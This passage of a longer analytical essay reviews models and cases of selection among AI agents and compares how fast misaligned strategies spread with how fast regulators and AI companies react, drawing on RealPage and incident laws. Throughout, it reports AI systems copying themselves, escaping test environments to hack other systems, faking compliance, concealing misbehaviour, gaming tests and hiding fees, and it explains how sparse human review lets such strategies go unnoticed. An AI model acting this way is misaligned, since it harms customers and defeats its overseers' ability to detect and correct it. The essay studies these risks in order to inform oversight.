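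Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) defend a more worried view in *Reply to Boudry*. They had warned about "evolvable AI" in the journal PNAS earlier that year, and Boudry had replied there that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat but was less close than they claimed. Their strongest point, about breeding, is that testers of a complex system can only observe its behaviour, so they may miss rare catastrophic failures. For example, if a system fails once in 100,000 tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks has only about a 10% chance of revealing the failure. At a million tasks a day, the same system would fail about ten times a day.

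Müller and colleagues argue that the threat is near, citing experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They acknowledge that this ability didn't evolve. Feral selection would also require the copies to differ in lasting ways and survive people's attempts to delete them.

Müller and colleagues also appeal to the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The principle is a reason to act early, but it isn't evidence about which strategies selection favours. Boudry could accept it and still hold the same estimate of how close the danger is.

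### Machines that make machines

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) describes a market where selection has very bad results even though firms choose which machines to buy and can unplug any of them. Each machine consists of hardware and software. The software splits the machine's output between copies of itself and goods for people. Production uses up the hardware, so the population stays constant if each machine makes one copy.

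Suppose each machine gets enough electricity to produce three units of output. An efficient machine makes one copy and two units of goods. A copying error creates a rogue machine that makes 1.01 copies and 1.99 units of goods.

If buyers understand the software perfectly, rogue machines can have their own price. If that price is zero, a firm can't earn anything from a rogue machine's copies, so running the machine at full power would lose money. The firm gives it less electricity, and it makes at most one copy. Transparency doesn't guarantee this outcome, however. Ely and Szentes show that if all machines happened to sell at the same price, firms would power rogue machines as fully as efficient ones, and the rogue type would spread.

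If buyers can't observe the software at all, every machine has the same price and gets the same electricity. The rogue type then gains 1% on the rest per generation and takes about 460 generations to grow from 1% of the machines to half.

The most important case is the intermediate one, where buyers see a noisy reading of how many copies the seller's machine made. Suppose the reading can be wrong by up to 0.1 in either direction, and the likelihood of an error falls linearly to zero at those limits. An efficient machine makes one copy, so any reading between 0.9 and 1.1 looks normal. The rogue machine makes 1.01 copies on average, so its reading looks abnormal only when the error is above 0.09, which happens 0.5% of the time. Even if buyers scrap every copy with an abnormal reading, the rogue machine leaves an average of 1.01 × 0.995, or about 1.005, copies, compared with one for the efficient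 machine.

Making the deviation half as large halves its reproductive advantage but cuts the risk of detection to a quarter. A small enough deviation therefore always gains more from extra copying than it loses through detection. Ely and Szentes prove that this makes the efficient market unstable unless the readings are perfect. In the only stable equilibrium, machines make only machines and people consume nothing.

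### Testing the zero-consumption result

The theorem doesn't establish how long the change takes. In the example, a deviation of about 1% does best, with an s of 0.005, and takes about 930 generations to grow from a 1% share to half. If the readings were ten times as precise, the best deviation would have an s of 0.00005 and take about 92,000 generations, which is 92,000 years with yearly generations or about ten years with hourly ones. These figures cover only the first small deviation, because Ely and Szentes don't model the path from the efficient market to the one without consumption.

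The proof also depends on errors becoming vanishingly rare near their limits. If every error between −0.1 and 0.1 were equally likely, the rogue machine would produce an abnormal reading 5% of the time. If buyers scrapped the copies with abnormal readings, it would leave only 0.96 copies, and small deviations would die out.

Buyers in the model also treat all readings in the normal range alike, which is sensible for each buyer while rogue machines are rare. A stricter rule could reverse the direction of selection. If everyone scrapped the machines with the highest 5% of readings, then under the original pattern of errors the rogue type would lose about 3% per generation relative to the efficient type. Following this rule would mean scrapping one good machine in twenty, so no buyer has a reason to do it alone, but a regulator could impose it.

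Longer records would also help. If buyers could average readings from a machine's last 100 ancestors, the typical error would shrink to about 0.004, and they would usually be able to detect a steady 1% excess.

The least realistic assumption today seems to be that machines install their own software and people can't modify it. If owners wiped one machine in 200 at random each generation and installed the efficient software, even the best deviation in the example would stop growing. Owners of AI agents can do this easily as long as they keep a version they trust. It would become much harder if AI systems designed successors that nobody could check. Reinstalling software would also give people a way to escape a market without consumption, where they still own the electricity but no firm can make a machine produce goods.

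I wouldn't treat zero consumption as a forecast, but the underlying mechanism could matter in ordinary markets. A marketplace might remove agents that attract unusually many complaints, but an agent that hides a 10p fee would probably stay well within the normal range, and it would still earn more than an honest rival.

### Farms that police each other

People are still the buyers in Ely and Szentes's market. In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) removes human control and asks whether AI agents could keep one another generous to people. Half of the agents in the model run barley farms and half run hops farms. Each barley farm meets a random hops farm, and they produce beer only if both agree to trade. Each farm then gives some of its beer to people and invests the rest in expansion. Some farms die every round, and farms that invested more are more likely to fill the vacant places with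 new farms. A new farm inherits its parent's constitution, a short list of written principles that trading partners can read.

Simple altruism collapses because a farm that gives away half its beer expands only half as fast as one that keeps it all. If 40% of farms die each round, as in Chassang's simulation, selfish farms grow from 1% of the population to half in about 15 rounds.

An altruistic enforcer also refuses to trade with farms that don't share. That works at first, but a farm loses nothing by dropping the refusal rule while everyone else shares. Once enough farms have dropped it, selfish farms can find partners again. Norm enforcers prevent this by also refusing to trade with farms that lack the same rule. In a very large population of norm enforcers, a rare mutant finds almost nobody to trade with and dies out.

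In a smaller population with repeated mutations, even norm enforcers eventually lose to selfish farms. Enforcers don't trade with selfish farms, so a farm's chance of finding a partner equals its own type's share of the population. If enforcers give away half their beer, they expand faster than selfish farms only when they make up more than two-thirds of the population, while selfish farms need just over a third. Chance is therefore more likely to turn a population of enforcers selfish than the reverse. If mutations are rare and equally common in both directions, Chassang's formula implies that a population of ten farms would consist of enforcers only about 0.2% of the time in the long run.

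Pragmatic norm enforcers share their beer and refuse outsiders only while they are a large majority. Otherwise, they behave like selfish farms, so they have no disadvantage while they are few. Chassang proves that if they start sharing only above two-thirds of the population, and then give away half their beer, they make up the whole population at least half the time in the long run, again assuming that mutations are rare.

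Chassang tested these ideas with 100 farms run by the language model GPT-6 Luna. These are averages over ten runs of 100 rounds:

| Starting principles | Share of beer given to people | Beer given to people | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give away at least half | 14% | 2,371 | 99% |
| Also refuse partners that don't share | 22% | 3,412 | 92% |
| Also refuse partners without the same rule | 27% | 3,472 | 76% |
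| Relax the rules when sharing is low | 33% | 4,334 | 77% |

The norm enforcers gave people a larger share than the simpler enforcers did, but hardly any more beer, because the many refused trades reduced production. The pragmatic version gave the most, though the evidence for its lead is modest (p ≈ 0.05). Sharing declined in every version.

Selection may not explain the whole decline. After every round, each farm revised its constitution, and one in four also had a principle rewritten from scratch. Chassang observed commitments to people weakening or being replaced by notes about seeds, which could happen through rewriting alone. The main comparison had no version with random replacement, like the one Pilgrim and colleagues ran, so it can't separate the effects of selection from those of rewriting.

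The approach also works only if agents need each other and know each other's principles. If one company controlled all production, no partner could refuse to trade with it.

### Prices, rivals and fixed goals

Competition may also restrain misaligned agents without replacing any of them. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) studies firms whose AI agents have fixed goals. Each agent values both its firm's profit and its own score on an unauthorised task, such as gaming a performance test, and divides the firm's computing capacity between that task and useful work.

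When many agents divert capacity, firms have less useful AI for their workers to use, so they want fewer workers and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes each remaining unit of useful AI more profitable, which gives agents a reason to return to useful work. In Pinter's example, halving the useful capacity raises the value of an additional unit by about 74% if the risk to profits stays the same. An agent that cares only slightly about its score may not divert anything, so a misaligned goal can exist without affecting behaviour.

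Shared risk weakens this discipline. Pinter assumes that diversion makes a common loss more likely, for instance because an agent's unauthorised actions disrupt other firms. The loss destroys profits but doesn't affect the agents' scores. As the risk grows, agents expect less reward from useful work, so they divert more, which raises the risk further.

In one example, the same agents can end up diverting either 3% or 87% of capacity. At 3%, the probability of a common loss is about 14% and firms expect to keep 86% of their profits. At 87%, a common loss is almost certain and firms expect to keep about 2%. There is also an equilibrium at 35%, but small errors in expectations push the market away from it.

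Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible values, and their central estimates implied a single equilibrium with little diversion. These estimates are informed guesses at best, because nobody has measured how strongly deployed agents value such scores.

Competition between AI advisers might help in another way. Collina and colleagues show that a person who consults several imperfectly aligned AI systems can do almost as well as with a perfectly aligned one, if some weighted average of the systems' aims comes close to the person's own. For example, if one shopping assistant favours brand A and another favours brand B, their biases can cancel out. But if both earn commission on expensive phones, no weighting removes their shared bias. The condition is easier to meet when advisers differ, so the similarity between today's models may limit this benefit.

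### Rewarding and punishing AI systems

Lo and Zhao found that helpful behaviour erodes if people give helpful systems no special support, but that selection can favour it if people restore mainly the helpful systems after a failure that hits a whole lineage. Helping then works like insurance. It slows the lineage's growth in normal times but protects it after a failure.

Let p be the probability of such a failure per AI generation and c the fraction of resources that helping costs. People restore a helpful system with probability t, which is above one half, and a self-directed one with probability 1 − t. The lineage's own capacity to recover is h times what people provide. When restoration is the only support people give, the share of helpful behaviour that maximises long-run growth is

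p/c − (1 − p)(1 − t + h)/(2t − 1)

with negative results counting as zero and results above one as one. If p is 5% and c is 10%, this gives:

| Accuracy of human restoration (t) | No capacity to recover alone | Own capacity 20% of what people provide |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 31% |
| 90% | 38% | 14% |
| 80% | 18% | 0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0% |

Depending on people isn't enough to make selection favour helpful AI systems. When checks are 70% accurate, selection favours zero helpfulness even among systems that can't recover by themselves, because too many self-directed systems get the same protection without being helpful. People also have to keep paying for the checks. Lo and Zhao point out that everyone may share the benefits, which tempts people to leave the checking to others.

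Punishment has limits too. In another version of the model, people restrict the copying of systems they judge to be self-directed. A penalty of 30%, for example, means that such a system leaves 30% fewer copies. There are four types of system. Self-directed systems ignore people's wishes, and compliant ones help at a cost of 10%. Fakers pay 15% to look compliant, and escapers pay 20% to copy themselves outside human control. The evaluators misjudge self-directed and compliant systems 10% of the time. Relative growth per generation is then:

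| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Faking | Escaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | **0.91** | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.73 | **0.87** | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.82 | **0.85** | 0.80 |

Compliance does best only when the penalty is between about 0.12 and 0.56. Below that range, systems do better by ignoring people. Above it, compliant systems lose more from occasional mistaken punishment than they would from faking compliance. Lo and Zhao cite a similar real case, in which reasoning models that developers penalised for visible misbehaviour learned to conceal it.

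Better evaluation is more useful than harsher punishment here. If the error rate falls to 5%, the upper limit on the penalty disappears, and even a total ban on copying favours compliance. If faking costs 11% instead of 15%, no penalty favours compliance at the original error rate.

### Whether shorter generations change the outcome

If generations become shorter but every advantage, cost and error per generation stays the same, none of these models gives a different outcome. In practice, some of those quantities depend on calendar time or on how long people can observe a system, so the outcome may change:

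| Model | Effect of shorter generations | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks's selfish systems | Date only | Selfishness has an advantage in every generation |
| Domesticated selection | Possibly the outcome | A shorter ranking period can reward different behaviour, such as overly generous return terms |
| Machines that make machines | Date only | Small deviations still escape detection |
| Farms that simply share | Date only | Sharing always slows expansion |
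| Farms that enforce sharing | Possibly the outcome | The number of mutations per generation may change |
| Pinter's fixed goals | Neither | The main model has no generations |
| Collina's competing advisers | Neither | Nobody replaces the advisers |
| Restoration of helpful systems | Possibly the outcome | Failures per generation may become rarer |
| Penalties on self-directed systems | Possibly the outcome | Evaluators may make more mistakes |

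Shorter generations could even help the enforcing farms. If farms die and expand more often but rewrite their principles no more often than before, enforcers have more generations to exclude one mutant before the next appears. If rewriting speeds up as well, that benefit disappears.

Shorter generations could make restoration much less effective. Suppose an AI generation lasts six months and a shared failure happens every ten years on average, so the chance of a failure per generation, p, is 5%. With perfect restoration and a 10% cost of helping, the best helpful share is 50%. If generations shorten to a month but failures are no more frequent, p falls to 0.8%. The best helpful share then drops to 8% if helping still costs 10% per generation, but stays at 50% if the cost falls in proportion to generation length.

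When penalties are used, the danger is that evaluators see less of each system before judging it and so make more errors. At an error rate of 20%, only penalties between about 0.16 and 0.28 favour compliance. At error rates above 27%, no penalty does.

Even when shorter generations change only the date, they can move it by more than the number of generations suggests. In the example with the more precise readings, the rogue machines need about 92,000 years to reach half the population with yearly generations. Weekly generations would cut this to about 1,800 years if the readings stayed as precise. But a week's reading would probably be noisier than a year's. If its errors were √52 (about seven) times as large, the rogue machines would need only about 34 years.

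## Turnover rates at which misaligned strategies spread before oversight reacts

Rogue machines that need 34 years to reach half a market are dangerous only if nobody stops them for 34 years. Premise 6 compares a strategy's takeover time with the oversight lag, the time from its first harmful use to an effective response. If L is the lag, G the generation time and s the selection strength, the takeover-time formula implies that a strategy grows from share p0 to share p1 before the response arrives if

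G < s × L / ln[p1(1 − p0) / (p0(1 − p1))]

At s = 0.05, growing from 1% to 50% takes about 92 generations, so the strategy gets there first if more than 92 generations fit into the lag. Here are the thresholds for several lags:

| Oversight lag | Example | Strategy wins if a generation is shorter than |
|---|---|---|
| 35 seconds | OpenAI's system for halting its models | 0.4 seconds |
| 72 hours | New York's deadline for reporting AI incidents | 47 minutes |
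| 15 days | California's deadline | 3.9 hours |
| 180 days | One landlord's deadline for changing its pricing software | 2 days |
| 2 years | Round figure for comparison | 7.9 days |
| 37 months | RealPage, from exposure to federal settlement | 12 days |
| 7 years | Rough average for detecting a cartel | 28 days |

Several of these examples cover only part of a full lag, so their thresholds are too low. The threshold also changes with the strategy's advantage and its starting share. For a two-year lag and a target of 50%:

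| Selection strength (s) | Starting at 10% | Starting at 1% | Starting at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.3 days | 1.6 days | 19 hours |
| 0.05 | 17 days | 7.9 days | 4.0 days |
| 0.2 | 66 days | 32 days | 16 days |

The threshold is proportional to both s and L, so a given percentage error in either one changes the threshold by the same percentage. The starting share has a much smaller effect.

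If a firm copies its best agent into every slot, that agent's strategy spreads through the firm in one generation, and no outside authority is likely to act before Sunday. The formula is more useful for strategies that have to spread from seller to seller. Half the market is also an arbitrary threshold, since customers lose money to hidden fees from the first sale.

### How long cartels last

The oversight lag consists of detection, decision and enforcement. Detection ends when someone who can act, or alert those who can, notices the harm. Decision ends when an authority commits to a case, and enforcement ends when the practice stops.

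Price-fixing cases provide some of the best real data on detection time, because investigators usually try to establish when an agreement began. Bryant and Eckard (1991), in *Price Fixing: The Probability of Getting Caught*, studied cartels that the US government eventually prosecuted. They estimated that a cartel's chance of getting caught in a given year was at most 13% to 17%, which implies an average wait of at least six to eight years. Levenstein and Suslow's 2006 survey, *What Determines Cartel Success?*, found that cartels last about five years on average, though many collapse within a year and others last more than ten.

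Some cartels end because their members cheat one another, so a cartel's lifetime doesn't exactly measure the oversight lag. Both figures also leave out undiscovered cartels, so the true lag is probably longer. Navinder Sarao was charged five years after his spoofing, which suggests that trading cases can be just as slow.

Pricing agents may be harder to catch than human cartels. Investigators can search a cartel's emails or offer leniency to the first member who confesses. If two agents have separately learned that undercutting doesn't pay, there may be no agreement to find and nobody who knows enough to confess.

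### The RealPage case

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. ProPublica published the first major investigation of it in October 2022. Calder-Wang and Kim later collected landlords' adoption dates from old industry surveys, press releases and social media profiles to reconstruct how such software had spread (*Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, 2026).

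| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About 2005 | Landlords start to adopt rent-pricing software |
| About 2016 | Its use reaches "critical mass", according to a trade group |
| December 2017 | RealPage buys its main rival's product, LRO |
| End of 2019 | About 25% of apartment buildings in 50 large metropolitan areas use such software |
| October 2022 | ProPublica publishes its investigation, and tenants soon begin to sue |
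| 23 August 2024 | The Justice Department sues RealPage |
| 24 November 2025 | The department files a proposed settlement |
| October 2026 | A court filing records approval of nearly $360 million for renters |

Detection took between six and 17 years, depending on when the harm began. Calder-Wang and Kim tested whether landlords' rents looked more like those of firms that each maximise their own profit or those of a group that maximises its joint profit. They found that the joint-profit model fitted better among landlords who used the same software, but they found no significant evidence of coordination between users of different products. The estimated difference in 2019 was $25 a month per apartment, across about 4.2 million apartments.

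The harm was harder to see because the same software also helped landlords respond quickly to weak demand. During the recession of 2008 to 2010, landlords who used it charged lower rents and filled more of their apartments than similar landlords who didn't. A regulator who looked only at those years would have seen only that benefit. Calder-Wang and Kim also note that their test can't establish how the coordination arose or whether it was illegal.

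Secrecy explains little of the delay. According to ProPublica, RealPage told landlords on its website that they could beat the market by 3% to 7%. As early as 2007, a property executive had told a trade publication that raising rents together helped every landlord. The Justice Department spent months examining RealPage in 2017, five years before the press did, but it was reviewing the company's proposed purchase of LRO, which it allowed.

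The decision to sue took another 22 months, from ProPublica's investigation to the federal lawsuit. Enforcement took 15 more months, if the proposed settlement counts as its end. According to the Justice Department, the public had 60 days to comment before a court could approve the terms, but RealPage agreed to follow them in the meantime.

Enforcement has taken longer for other defendants. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of North Carolina issued its *Final Judgment* (2026) against Greystar, the country's largest property manager, in March. The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) for another landlord, Willow Bridge, dates from July and allows the company 180 days to stop using software that breaks the judgment's terms. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that state claims continued after the federal deal. In the District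 of Columbia, a judge has cancelled the 29 March 2027 trial date, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

### The laws that followed

Legislators moved at about the same pace as the courts. Consumer Reports' *How U.S. States are Tackling Algorithmic Pricing* counted seven state bills on algorithmic price-fixing in 2024 and 33 by July 2025. Most dealt with rents. Colorado's legislature passed one, but the governor vetoed it.

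California's governor signed a law in October 2025, almost exactly three years after ProPublica's investigation. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers every industry. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire*, the law prohibits anticompetitive agreements involving a "common pricing algorithm", meaning one that two or more parties use and that relies on competitors' data. It also forbids coercing anyone into adopting a recommended price.

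New York followed ten days later with a ban on rent-setting algorithms. Several cities, including San Francisco and Philadelphia, had acted sooner, according to Vinson & Elkins' *New York Enacts S7882 Prohibiting Algorithmic Coordination in Residential Rent-Setting*. Skadden's *New York Algorithmic Pricing Law Enacted as Other Jurisdictions Weigh Controls* (2026) reports that RealPage is challenging the New York law. Connecticut's ban on certain rent-setting software took effect in January 2026, and New Jersey's restrictions will take effect in July 2027, nearly five years after the investigation.

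Passing a new law adds years to the first case but can shorten later ones, because prosecutors no longer have to persuade a court that the practice is illegal. The law helps only if the next strategy resembles the last one. California's definition seems to leave out a seller whose own agent, used by nobody else, learns that price wars are unprofitable.

### Reporting deadlines and European powers

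Deadlines for reporting AI incidents are far shorter. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), New York will require large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours starting in January 2027. Since January 2026, California has required them to report within 15 days.

These deadlines cover only a small part of the oversight lag. They run from when a developer learns of an incident to when the report arrives, so they exclude the time it takes to detect the incident and the time authorities take to decide what to do. The thresholds of 47 minutes and four hours would therefore apply only if developers detected incidents and authorities acted on reports without delay. An agent that hides delivery fees wouldn't normally trigger a report at all.

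Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, The Next Web, August 2026).

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, but the Act's duties for high-risk systems won't apply until December 2027 or August 2028, more than six years later (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*). Most agents count as AI systems under the Act but not necessarily as high-risk ones, so few duties may apply to a shop's pricing agent even then. National authorities and the EU's AI Office share enforcement, which Gardhouse and colleagues expect to complicate decisions about who should act.

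An early test of how quickly oversight reacts is under way. On 22 July 2026, The Times reported that an OpenAI agent had hacked a rival platform by itself. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) cites the case. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, said that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

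More than four months therefore passed between the newspaper report of such a case and a formal investigation, although the Commission's powers began only 11 days after the report. The full lag must be longer, because the intrusion and its discovery came before the report.

### Reviews and halts inside AI companies

AI companies can see their own agents' records and don't need a court's permission to stop them, so their lags could be much shorter. But people read very few of those records. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week and that people read about 50 of them. The monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, so people read about one in a million of all transcripts, or fewer. At OpenAI, the comparable share for internal coding agents is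 between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000.

Suppose staff picked their 50 transcripts at random from the flagged ones. If a harmful strategy accounted for 1% of the flags, they would have about a 40% chance of seeing it in a given week. If it accounted for 0.1%, they would need about 20 weeks on average to see it. In practice, software filters and summarises the flagged cases first, so the selection isn't random. This could make detection much quicker, or hide a strategy indefinitely if the filter misses it.

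Human review also slows down the work. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic estimate that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input, so removing all that waiting could make the sessions five times as fast. If this also cut the length of each generation to a fifth, a company would gain that speed by removing its reviewers.

Stopping an agent can be very fast once somebody gives the order. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds. But if detection takes 15 days, the total response time is still about 15 days, and the threshold is still about four hours. Knight Capital's staff received warning emails over an hour before the market opened, but nobody read them.

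OpenAI has also paused for longer. On 18 August 2026, it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (2026). It again stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

Unlike a lawsuit, a pause stops the copying while people work out what happened. Days on which nobody trains or copies a model add no generations to the lag. The phone-case seller, for example, could cancel one Sunday's replacement to get a second week to read the winner's instructions. Competitors that keep going may gain ground, so a company has more reason to pause over a danger to itself than over a danger to its customers.

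### Strategies that nobody notices until they are common

The basic formula treats the lag as fixed, however common the strategy is, but a rare strategy may attract no attention. Rent-pricing software had spread to about a quarter of apartment buildings nearly three years before ProPublica's investigation. Two years after the investigation, the White House's *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) still put RealPage's own share at nearly one in four apartments in such buildings.

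A strategy takes about three-quarters as long to grow from 1% to 25% as it does to grow from 1% to 50%. If a two-year response begins only when the strategy reaches 25%, the strategy reaches 50% before the response is complete if generations last up to 33 days. If the response begins at 1%, this happens only if generations last up to 7.9 days.

Detection can also depend partly on chance. Let h be the rate at which an authority would discover the strategy if every seller used it, and suppose the rate is proportionally lower when fewer do. The chance that the strategy reaches p1 without anyone noticing is then

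[(1 − p1) / (1 − p0)]^(h × G/s)

If an authority would need six months on average to notice a strategy that everybody used, h is 2 per year. With s at 0.05, a strategy then has a 10% chance of growing from 1% to half the market unnoticed if generations last a month, 59% if they last a week, and 93% if they last a day. Starting from 0.01% instead of 1% barely changes these figures, because the authority is very unlikely to notice the strategy while it is that rare.

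Watching for a trend would help oversight. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, discuss the related problem of groups of AI agents that together become as capable as a general intelligence. There may be no clear moment when this happens, so they suggest that overseers may need to track how fast the group's abilities grow, in addition to setting alarms at a fixed threshold.

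The same idea works for a market. Suppose a marketplace samples its sellers every month and finds that 0.1%, then 0.2%, then 0.4% of them hide fees. If the odds keep doubling each month, these sellers will make up half the market about eight months after the third sample. An alarm set at 25% would go off only about seven weeks before then. But the marketplace has to know what to count, and the first sellers to hide fees may do it in a way the sampling doesn't check for.

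### Oversight that uses AI

AI could speed up the authorities as well as the agents. If it divided both the oversight lag and the generation time by ten, the same number of generations would fit into the lag, so misaligned strategies would spread just as far before oversight reacted. If only the agents sped up, more generations would pass before regulators could respond.

AI is unlikely to shorten every part of the lag equally. A monitoring program can read every listing on a marketplace overnight, but it can't shorten a 60-day comment period or the wait for a court date. If AI had exposed RealPage's effect on rents on the first day, and every later step had taken as long as it did, the lag would still have been 37 months.

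Automated monitors also have weaknesses. A monitor built on the same model as the agents it checks may share their blind spots, and penalties can favour agents that merely look compliant. A monitor that raises many false alarms may lengthen the decision stage by much of the time it saves in detection, because somebody has to examine each alarm before punishing a seller.

Reed and colleagues argue that checking afterwards becomes ineffective with autonomous AI and that regulation has to become active. One reason is that no single firm has all the relevant information. The developer knows how a model tends to fail, while the business using it knows how it will be used. An investigation that needs information from both could take longer than one into a single firm, however good the monitoring software is.

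Rules that prevent a harm would remove the need for oversight to react faster than a strategy spreads. For example, a marketplace could require sellers to show the full price, including delivery, in the first listing. Hiding a fee would then be technically impossible on that site, however fast the tactic could otherwise spread. Stock exchanges similarly halt trading automatically in response to price moves, without waiting for anyone to diagnose the cause. But someone has to foresee the harm well enough to write the rule.

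### Responses that leave the strategy in place

An authority can act in time and still fail to stop a misaligned strategy if its response only slows the spread. Suppose a fine arrives when 10% of agents hide fees, and it reduces their advantage from 0.05 to 0.02 per generation. These agents still reach half the market 110 generations later, compared with 44 without the fine.

To reverse the spread, the response has to make s negative. If it changes s from 0.05 to −0.05, the strategy falls from 50% back to 1% in 92 generations, as many as it took to rise. Fast turnover helps here, because the decline takes 21 months with weekly replacement and 92 years with yearly replacement.

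The payments in the RealPage case look small by this test. The settlement covers tenants who rented between October 2018 and November 2025, according to the official settlement website (Angeion Group, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*). If the $25 monthly markup applied to 4.2 million apartments throughout that period, renters paid almost $9 billion extra. The settlement fund of $359,925,000 is about 4% of that. This is a rough comparison, because Calder-Wang and Kim estimated the markup only up to 2019 and the defendants deny wrongdoing.

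Future fines may not be large enough either. According to Baker McKenzie (2026), New York's maximum civil fine for a business is $1 million. At $25 a month per apartment, a landlord with 10,000 apartments would gain $3 million a year from the markup, so one maximum fine would remove four months' gain. The law also allows prison sentences of up to four years, which may deter managers more than the fine deters their company.

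The federal settlement changes RealPage's software. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), RealPage can keep selling its products, but they generally can't use competing landlords' private data when they recommend a rent. RealPage may train its models on private data only if the data is at least a year old and doesn't come from active leases. Any limits on price changes must treat increases and decreases alike, and a monitor will check compliance for at least three years.

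Changing the software could be much faster than waiting for landlords to drop it. Calder-Wang and Kim put RealPage's market share above 80% after it bought LRO, so an update by one company changes the behaviour of most users at once. This concentration also helped the practice spread. No single supplier can correct a trick that thousands of sellers have written into their own agents' instructions.

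Firms can also replace a banned strategy with one the ban doesn't cover. The settlement restricts the use of competitors' private data, but the language-model agents that Fish and colleagues tested kept prices high when they could see only their own results and their rival's past prices. If landlords switched to such agents, they might keep rents high without breaking the settlement's data rules, and the delay before oversight reacts would start again.

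Some laws give sellers time to change strategy before enforcement. Maryland's 2026 restrictions on personalised food prices require officials to notify a seller of a violation and allow 45 days to correct it. A seller that corrects it in time avoids enforcement for that violation. This is reasonable for honest mistakes, but a seller that replaces its agents daily could try 45 new versions before the deadline.

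### How fast strategies really spread

Generation times vary enormously between populations, but only the figure for workplaces comes from direct measurement. The last column gives the growth in odds per generation that a strategy would need to go from 1% to 50% within two years:

| What gets replaced | Generation time | Basis | Growth in odds needed per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| US business establishments | Nearly 8 years | Measured from closures | About 54 million-fold |
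| A seller's pricing software | 1 year | Guess | Tenfold |
| The model behind an agent | 6 months | Guess; release dates are public, but replacement in use is not | Threefold |
| Trading programs inside a firm | 1 week | Guess | 4.5% |
| Agents' prompts, replaced weekly | 1 week | Guess | 4.5% |
| Agents' prompts, replaced daily | 1 day | Guess | 0.6% |
| Agents' prompts, rewritten automatically | 1 hour | Guess | 0.03% |

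Selection through firm closures is far too slow to spread a strategy before oversight reacts, if oversight takes two years. A strategy could spread quickly with new models, but only if most users chose the new model for reasons connected with that strategy or with a trait correlated with it. Prompts are the most plausible route, since even a small advantage per round would be enough.

The low percentages in the last rows can be misleading, because shorter rounds usually also reduce the advantage per round. In the earlier example of a 5% yearly advantage and a switch to daily rounds, the strategy spreads before a two-year response only if it keeps the full advantage in every round. If daily luck makes the ranking less reliable, the strategy takes 4.8 years to spread, which is faster than the response only in a slow cartel case.

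Measuring the spread directly avoids this problem, because the race depends on the growth in log-odds per year, s/G, and not on s and G separately. Beating a two-year lag takes a gain of about 2.3 a year, which means that the odds grow tenfold every year. Three practices give some idea of actual speeds:

| Practice | Spread | Gain in log-odds per year | Time from 1% to 50% at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
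| Rent-pricing software in US apartment buildings | 1% in 2005 (assumed) to 25% in 2019 | 0.25 | 18 years |
| Pricing software at German petrol stations | 1% (assumed) to between 20% and 30% within a year | 3.2 to 3.7 | 15 to 17 months |
| Research and development work led by AI at Anthropic | Under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August | At least 7.1 | 8 months or less |

Researchers or the company estimated the shares at the end of each period, but both 1% starting points for pricing software are guesses. If only 0.1% of apartment buildings had used the software in 2005, the log-odds of its use would have risen by about 0.41 a year.

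The rent software became common because detection took so long; it spread much too slowly to outpace a two-year response. At its early pace, the German software would have reached half the market within two years, but it hadn't reached half by the end of the data. Anthropic's figure comes from one company, whose managers can change how everyone there works without any competitor having to copy them.

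These cases show that a practice can spread within months without any firm closing, while the authorities in the RealPage case needed 22 months just to decide to sue. The cases don't measure how fast selection acts on misaligned goals, because landlords and petrol stations bought software that a vendor was promoting, and Anthropic chose to give AI more of its work.
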